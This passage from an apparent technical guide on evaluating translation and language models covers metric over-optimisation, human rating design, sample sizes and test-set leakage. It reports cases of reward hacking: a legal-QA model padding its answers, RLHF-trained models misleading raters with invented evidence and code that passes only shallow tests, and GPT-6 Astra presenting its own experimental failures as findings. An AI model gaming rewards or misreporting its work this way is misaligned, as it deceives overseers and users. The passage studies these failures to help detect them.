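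### Watching the checks during training

A metric can pass all these tests and still fail once training changes what the system writes. Developers should therefore plot the target score alongside measures not used in the reward, and stop training when the target score keeps rising while the others get worse.

In this invented example, a team trains an English–German translation system on a quality estimation (QE) reward. After every 200 updates, the team uses the system to translate the same 500 sentences, 200 of which contain numbers.

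| Updates | QE score (the target) | Correct language | Output length ÷ source length | Numbers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 99% | 1.08 | 95% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 99% | 1.07 | 96% |
| 400 | 0.83 | 99% | 1.07 | 95% |
| 600 | 0.85 | 98% | 1.01 | 90% |
| 800 | 0.88 | 97% | 0.88 | 82% |

Judging by the QE score alone, the system improved throughout, but judging by the other columns, it seems to have begun leaving things out after 400 updates. At 600, the share of sentences passing the number check has fallen by 5 percentage points, or 10 sentences. For two separate samples of 200, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. At 800, the fall is 13 points, about four standard errors. The team should stop and return to the version from 400 updates. It could have decided sooner by reading the sentences whose numbers were right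 at 400 and wrong at 600.

Some measures, such as BLEU, can fall even when translations improve. A missing number or text in the wrong language is nearly always a fault, so checks for these are easier to interpret.

### A diagnostic that failed along with the reward

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) study a case where a monitoring measure resembles the target. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions using a deliberately bad reward. The reward counted case citations, legal terms and total words, and ignored whether the answer was right.

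| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| "Confidence Theater Score" | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The model had mostly stopped answering. It had to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. The responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the answer. The model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, and the experiment cannot show how much each explanation contributed. The model got 66% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered right, but that is too small a sample to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

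The Confidence Theater Score was meant to warn of this by measuring how lawyerly a response looked. Its formula included citations and legal terms, but the score depended mostly on length. Before training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and a correct two-word response, "Answer: Yes", got 0.445. After training, almost every response scored about 0.99, the score's ceiling, because the reward had also pushed up length. The score could then no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

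A second diagnostic checked whether citations looked plausible, but for a bare case name it required only that each party's name have at least three characters. All 12 case names the program found in one set of responses passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking up citations in a legal database instead.

Two simple measures would have revealed the problem. The share of responses containing an answer fell by 79 percentage points, and response length settled at the token limit. Accuracy also fell early in training while the reward rose. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of 476. A developer who stopped at step 45 would have avoided most of the training run.

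A measure of quality therefore must not share features with the target. If the reward favours length, a score that rises with length cannot confirm that the responses improved. Length can still serve as a warning when it reaches a limit. The experiment used one model, one training run and a reward designed to fail, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

### What happens when a check joins the reward?

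Once a check has exposed a fault, developers often add the check to the reward to prevent that fault. For example, *R3S* (2026), which trains models to reason in many languages, uses its checks as a gate, as WALAR does with its language check. A response earns nothing unless it has the right format, is in the right language and does not repeat itself. If it passes, it earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one.

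*PEGRL* (2026) trains a model to translate and then edit its own translation, and penalises excessively long outputs. The reward for editing is zero if the model leaves a translation unchanged when its estimated quality is below 0.95. *HOMURA* (2026) covers translations that must fit a time limit. Pressure for brevity tends to produce telegram-like text, so an AI judge also scores each translation 1 or 0 for grammar, readability and keeping to one language.

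If a developer adds a check's score to the reward instead of using the check as a gate, the score has to be large enough to change which output gets the highest reward. In the legal experiment, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under the original reward, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. A correctness bonus of 1 would raise the short answer only to −0.1, so a long response with no answer would still score higher. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that the bonus would have to exceed about 2.

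A check in the reward also becomes a target, and training can exploit its faults. PEGRL's rule requires only that the edited text differ from the original, so changing a comma would avoid the zero. Liu and colleagues added WALAR's masking step because their word-alignment score encouraged text in mixed languages, which their language-identification program often missed. False alarms also do more harm in training. A reward that used the language check from WMT25 would penalise some correct Serbian and could push a system towards wording that the check recognises more easily.

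A perfect pass rate on a check that was part of the reward is weak evidence, because the system was trained to pass it. Developers should keep other checks out of the reward, for example by monitoring with a different language-identification program.

### Test sets for particular errors

All these checks mainly miss fluent, plausible errors of meaning. The translation that wrongly said a seller had run out of stock was in the right language, was of normal length and contained no wrong number or name. Simple checks are therefore useful for rejecting bad text, but text that passes them may still be wrong. WMT set up a test of how far such checks can go in its 2026 task on detecting error-free translations, which invited entries based on length ratios, language identification and file-format checks. To count as error-free, a translation needed a human score of at least 85 out of 100 and no marked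 errors.

One way to look for errors of meaning is to build a test set around them. Each of WMT's test suites combines source texts that target one difficulty, such as specialist terms or grammatical gender, with a method for judging the translations. WMT (2026) explains that misleading translations can otherwise become "hidden in the average". If an error lowers a sentence's score by 50 points but affects only 1% of sentences, the average falls by half a point. In a test suite made up of such sentences, the same error is obvious. Leading systems still had trouble with unusual input, complex language and specialist terms in the 2025 suites, which contained 72,449 source segments.

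Challenge sets can reveal errors in metrics. In WMT's 2026 task, participants called breakers wrote examples that they expected metrics to misjudge. The teams that built metrics then scored these examples along with the rest of the test data, and the breakers analysed the results. A developer can use such a set to compare candidate metrics before choosing one as a reward.

These sets cover only errors that somebody thought to include. WMT also publishes the source sentences, so later systems may train on them. A good score may then show only that a system has learned those examples.

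## How should human checks and held-out tests be designed?

People can find errors that programs miss, such as the wrong meaning in a fluent translation. But their ratings are expensive and inconsistent, so developers have to decide how many outputs people should read, which ones, and what to judge. Developers also need tests that they didn't use to build the system. A test becomes less trustworthy each time its results influence the next version.

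### How many outputs should people read?

Finding a fault takes far fewer outputs than showing that one system is slightly better than another. If a fault affects a share p of all outputs, a random sample of n outputs contains no faulty one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the developer needs

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

That comes to 59 outputs if the fault affects 5% of them, 299 if it affects 1%, and 2,995 if it affects one in 1,000. 3/p is a good approximation. By the same formula, a developer who reads 20 outputs and finds nothing wrong can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 14% of outputs. After 100 clean outputs, the limit is about 3%.

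These figures assume that readers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice a wrong date only half the time, a fault that affects 1% of outputs behaves like one that affects 0.5%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 598.

To compare two systems, a developer can show people pairs of outputs and count how often they prefer the new system's. Let q be the true share of preferences for the new system. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equal systems and requires 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. The number of judgments is then

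n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

| True preference for the new system | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Halving the gap between the preference rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. A team that collects 100 judgments can therefore detect a large improvement but will usually miss a preference of 55%, so it should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that the systems are equal. Ties increase the number of pairs needed. If raters see no difference in a third of the pairs, the team needs about 1,170 pairs to get 780 choices.

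The formula also assumes independent judgments, but people's judgments of the same pair are correlated, just as AI judges' votes are. If ten people each judge the same 78 pairs, and their judgments of the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the 780 judgments give only about as much information as 279 independent ones. It is usually better to have more pairs judged once each than a few pairs judged many times.

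### Blind paired comparison

A paired comparison shows the rater both systems' outputs for the same source, so differences in source difficulty don't add noise. If the two systems' scores on the same texts correlate at 0.75, pairing cuts the number of texts needed by three quarters.

The comparison is blind if the rater cannot tell which system wrote which output. A sound procedure is:

1. Choose the source texts at random before looking at any outputs.
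2. Generate one output from each system, with the settings that users will get.
3. Remove system names and any formatting that gives them away, and put the two outputs in random order.
4. Ask the rater which output is better, allowing ties, and ask separately whether either contains a serious error.
5. Stop at the number of judgments fixed in advance.

The separate question about errors matters because a preference combines many qualities. A rater may prefer a more natural translation without noticing that it changed a number. If the new system wins 56% of comparisons but makes twice as many serious errors as the old one, the developer needs to know both.

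The fixed stopping point matters because a team that tests for significance after each fifth of the data, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, raises its chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

### Reading where the metrics disagree

Reviewers find more faults per hour if they read only the outputs on which metrics disagree, because random samples contain few rare faults. But a sample chosen this way doesn't represent the system's ordinary output.

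In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 translations. Two metrics disagree strongly on 1,000 of them, and 30% of those contain a serious error. Only 2% of the other 9,000 do. The true error rate is therefore 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%. The table shows what a developer can expect from 200 human checks.

| Translations checked | Errors found | Error rate in the sample | Estimate for the whole system |
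|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | about 10 | 4.8% | 4.8%, standard error 1.5 points |
| 200 where the metrics disagree | about 60 | 30% | none |
| 100 from each group | about 32 | 16% | 4.8%, standard error 1.3 points |

The method in the last row works because the developer knows how large each group is. Weighting the two error rates by group size, 10% and 90%, removes the bias, and the sample still yields three times as many examples as a random one. Reading only the disagreements would have made the system look six times worse than it is and missed every error on which the metrics agreed.

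The bias can also distort comparisons. Suppose a developer optimises a system for a QE metric and then reads the sentences where the QE score rose and chrF fell. Those are the sentences where the system is most likely to have exploited the metric, so it will do worse on them than it does overall.

WMT uses a related kind of selection. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues sent only half of the test data to human raters, choosing the texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. Raters learn little about which system is better from nearly identical translations. The organisers had already selected the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty, using a program that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. These choices help to separate the systems, but the scores do not estimate how well a system translates typical text. Literary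 texts received the highest scores, and the organisers suggest that this may be partly because they had not been selected for difficulty.

### What ratings cost and how often raters agree

The 2025 competition shows in unusual detail how much work human evaluation takes. Raters used ESA to score translations in 14 language pairs, producing about 106,000 annotations. Based on average annotation times, this took roughly 2,100 hours. Segments were usually a paragraph or more, with about 100 words.

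Agreement is the correlation between raters on a fixed set of translations that every rater for that language pair scored. The last column gives the lowest and highest average scores among all entries, including the human translation.

| Language pair | Seconds per segment | Raters | Agreement | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 40.3 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |
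| English–Bhojpuri | 96.8 | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 94.9 |
| English–Icelandic | 62.0 | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5 to 87.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 23.0 | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8 to 90.3 |
| English–Italian | 100.7 | 7 | 0.51 | 53.4 to 79.4 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 to 89.2 |
| English–Chinese | 96.2 | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| English–Maasai | 56.9 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 to 9.8 |

At these speeds, checking 299 outputs for a fault that affects 1% of them takes between two and eight hours, depending on the language. Scoring both outputs in 780 pairs takes between 10 and 44 hours. Choosing between two outputs would be quicker than marking every error in both, so 10 to 44 hours is an upper estimate for a preference test.

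Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. The last column suggests that differences in quality between the translations explain agreement better, since a correlation depends on those differences as well as on how careful the raters are. If true quality has a standard deviation of 30 points and raters' errors have one of 15, two raters' scores will have a correlation of 900/(900 + 225), or 0.80. If the standard deviation of quality is 8 points instead, the same raters' scores will have a correlation of only 0.22.

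For Egyptian Arabic, many translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic and scored close to zero, so raters could easily agree. Chinese and Japanese translations were mostly good, so raters disagreed over small differences. Nearly all Maasai translations were bad. Ukrainian does not fit this pattern, but it had only two raters. The figure of 0.96 therefore doesn't prove that the Arabic raters were more careful than the Chinese ones. A developer comparing two good systems should expect agreement closer to 0.25.

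Low agreement on single texts does not make an average useless. Suppose a developer has a budget of N ratings and gives each text to k raters. If quality varies between texts with variance σs² and raters' errors have variance σr², the variance of the average score is

(kσs² + σr²)/N

With a fixed number of ratings, the average is most precise when each rating goes to a different text. A second rating of some texts is still worth collecting, because it shows how large the raters' errors are. WMT collected two ratings per segment, partly for this reason and partly because its separate competition for metrics needs reliable scores for individual segments.

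Averaging ratings cannot remove an error that raters share. Two people who both read quickly and reward fluency may agree closely and both be wrong. Developers can look for shared errors by planting known mistakes in a few outputs, but WMT dropped its quality-control items in 2025 because they were expensive and unreliable. It relied instead on the shared set of translations to identify unusually strict or inconsistent raters.

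### Showing several translations at once

If raters disagree because they lack a common standard, seeing several translations of the same text might help. Zouhar and colleagues tested this in 2026 with contrastive ESA, in which raters see translations side by side but still give each an absolute score. They used 97 English segments from the 2025 competition, with Japanese translations from nine systems and one human translator. Two of the translations appeared twice so the team could measure how consistently the same person rated them.

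| Translations shown together | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two raters | Difference between one person's two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The team recommends showing raters three translations of the same source at once. This reduced rating time by 31%, mostly because raters did not have to reread the source for each translation. They also marked about a fifth fewer errors, so some of the saving may have come from less thorough reading. Raters disagreed with each other less, but individual raters were no more self-consistent than before. Of the six raters who gave a limit, three said they could handle at most three translations at once, and two said two.

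The table compares versions of the new protocol. A smaller experiment, with four sources of translations, compared standard ESA with contrastive ESA showing one translation, which differs only in having clearer instructions, labelled score levels and a tutorial. The average difference between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but the time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. Better instructions thus improved agreement but slowed raters down, and showing translations together then saved time.

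Showing translations side by side could make one look worse because it happened to appear next to a better one. The measured effect averaged about half a point, and the largest estimate was 1.4 points. Random grouping spreads the effect across systems.

A developer needs fewer segments if the same person scores both systems. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the average 17-point difference between two raters corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the 10.5-point difference between one person's two ratings corresponds to about 13. To detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, a developer would need about 890 segments if different people scored the two systems and about 340 if the same person scored both. Both numbers would be higher if the true improvement varied from segment to segment.

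Even so, rankings near the top remain uncertain. In the official 2025 results for English–Japanese, the human translation came first, 3.4 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, Gemini and another system, Algharb, scored higher than the human translation in all four versions of the protocol. The two evaluations differed in their raters, instructions and selection of segments, so neither ranking is clearly right. A developer should not base an important decision on a lead of one or two points in a single human evaluation.

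### People's approval can also be over-optimised

A system trained to win people's approval can learn to exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that reflects what people approve of. The team used it on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the answers were correct.

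Training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3 for the programs. The trained models sometimes invented evidence or selected it misleadingly, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests a person was likely to try but failed on other inputs.

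The study could detect this because both tasks had known answers. A developer who measured only approval would have reported an improvement. The final human check should therefore differ from the judgments used in training. If quick preferences supplied the reward, the final raters should have more time, relevant expertise, and the source material or tools they need to verify claims. For a translation system, bilingual experts could check every number, name and negation in a small sample against the source.

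### High benchmark scores and work that falls short

Checking real work can also reveal faults that a combined benchmark score does not show. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six AI models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

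Such grading can find mistakes that a benchmark question with one correct answer would hardly reveal. In an earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too few tokens for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

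These shortfalls do not prove that the models' developers over-optimised for benchmarks, because the index and the graded tasks measure different abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that models with similar totals can have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Astra led in mathematics while Fable led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Both models averaged 65% on the graded tasks, so those averages did not show this difference either.

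Another reason for caution is that the earlier round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Hong and colleagues had also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which makes it less surprising that no model met the standard on the rest. Stronger evidence of over-optimisation would be that a model's benchmark scores rose after training on benchmark-like tasks while the graded quality of its work did not.

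### How repeated testing uses up a test set

A held-out test can mislead even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a team builds 20 equally good versions of a system and measures each with a standard error of 0.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the top-scoring version will, on average, appear about 0.93 points better than it is. The overestimate is 0.58 points with five versions and 1.25 points with 100.

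If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine, as in the ordinary-noise model, and choosing the winner is still the right decision. But it is a mistake to report its winning score as an estimate of its quality. Testing the winner once on new data gives an unbiased score.

The leak gets worse when each result guides the next attempt. For example, a website might report only the overall score of each submission to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A participant could submit 100 sets of random answers, then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%. Each set would now be slightly better than chance on this test. A majority vote over the 100 sets would score about 60% on it, but only 50% on new questions.

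Few teams do this deliberately, but ordinary development can have a similar effect. A team keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others, so some of the changes it keeps help only on that particular test set. The final system's score is then partly the sum of many small lucky gains. Developers should therefore use one test set for everyday decisions and another for the final report. If they change the system after seeing the final result, the final set has become a development set, and they need a new final set.

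### What to hold out

No single precaution protects against every kind of leak, because developers can fit a system to the texts, the metric or the people who judge it.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New texts each year | Memorised answers and tuning to old tests | Faults that the metric rewards on any text |
| Private test set | The same, for longer | Mistakes in the test that outsiders cannot inspect |
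| Metric kept in reserve | Faults that only the optimised metric rewards | Faults that both metrics reward |
| Limit on submissions | Choosing the luckiest of many versions | Repeated tests on a similar set elsewhere |
| New raters with a different task | Tuning to earlier judgments | Errors that convince the new raters too |

WMT creates new test sets every year. For 2025, the organisers collected news from February and social media posts from March and April, and had people translate them specifically for the competition. This reduced but did not eliminate the risk that a system had seen the texts during training. For example, the Japanese literary texts had only recently appeared in the online archive the organisers used, but the stories dated from 1938 and 1942. WMT (2026) set a deadline two weeks after the release of the 2026 test texts and directed teams to earlier years' sets for development.

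New texts do not correct a biased metric, because a system that has learned to exploit a QE metric will usually do so on this year's news as well as last year's. The human ratings, which nobody had seen in advance, showed that the 2025 automatic ranking overrated some entries. WMT's metrics competition has the same protection, because it compares the metrics' 2026 scores with contrastive ESA ratings of new translations.

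A private test set can last for several years, but its owner has to run every system on it or send the questions to the system's provider, which exposes the questions even if the answers stay private. Outsiders also cannot check for wrong references or badly worded questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the test and release the rest when a replacement is ready.

A metric remains held out only as long as developers do not optimise for it. Entrants in the 2025 translation competition had already used one of the organisers' safeguards, an AI judge, as a training reward. Organisers can delay such optimisation by announcing the final metric only after submissions close and by changing it from year to year. Within a company, one team can build the system while another chooses the held-out metric and reports only whether the system passed.

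Limits on submissions give each team fewer chances to score well by luck. WMT accepts one primary submission per team for human evaluation, and in 2025 teams had a week after the deadline to choose it. The limit is less effective if a team can compare its versions on the same test before choosing, so a stricter rule would require teams to choose before any scores appear.

### A holdout that reveals less

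Another approach is to reduce how much each test result discloses. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, designed a method for analysts who need to consult the same held-out data many times. The analyst has a training set and asks a program about the holdout without ever seeing it:

1. The program computes the score on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows.
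3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is about 2 points. If a system scores 75.0 in training and 74.2 on the holdout, the program returns 75.0, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 75.0 and 70.0, the program returns a number near 70, which is a sign of overfitting. Answers like the second one reveal something about the holdout, so the program gives only a limited number of them before the analyst has to collect new data.

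The team tested the method on random data in which no feature predicted the label, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. They had an analyst repeatedly use the holdout to decide which features to include. With an ordinary holdout and 500 selected features, the classifier appeared to be about 63% accurate, while the accuracy reported with the reusable holdout stayed close to 50%.

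This protection has drawbacks. The noise hides small improvements, so the holdout has to be large, which makes the method better suited to automatic scoring of thousands of examples than to human evaluation of a few hundred. The method also assumes that the training and held-out examples come from the same source, and it only keeps the score accurate for new examples of the same kind. If the metric is biased, the reusable holdout will give an accurate estimate of a misleading score.

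Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler rule based on the same principle. A public leaderboard should report a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a meaningful margin, and otherwise repeat the old score. Participants then learn almost nothing from tiny random changes, which makes the attack with 100 sets of random answers much less effective.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

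Selecting the best of many private attempts became a public controversy in 2025. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that a few companies could test many unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

They also found that the companies had unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly released weights had received less than a third between them. To test whether this data was useful, they trained models on different mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

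LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the interpretation. It replied that its private testing policy was public and open to all providers, that testing helped providers find the version people preferred, and that new votes kept correcting a model's score after release. It objected that the paper's simulations treated real differences between versions as luck. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge on a fixed set of questions, so the gain there was not measured on the live leaderboard.

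If 27 equally good model variants each receive 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best variant will appear about 13 points too high. That corresponds to winning 51.9% of comparisons instead of 50%, which is enough to change the order of closely ranked models but not to move a mediocre one to the top. Basing the released model's published score only on new votes, not on those used to select it, would remove the effect.

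A larger gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants, so LMArena is right that it would not be luck. But the gain may reflect success with this site's voters and questions more than general quality, and private tests let a company search for the variants that do best with them. The paper's experiment with Arena data supports this concern, though it cannot show how much any company benefited.

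The tested system also has to be the one that users receive. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place on LMArena. The version Meta had released ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, TechCrunch reported in April 2025. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site limit the number of private variants and stop providers from withdrawing scores. Publishing the number of attempts alongside the winning score would also let readers estimate how much of that score could be luck.
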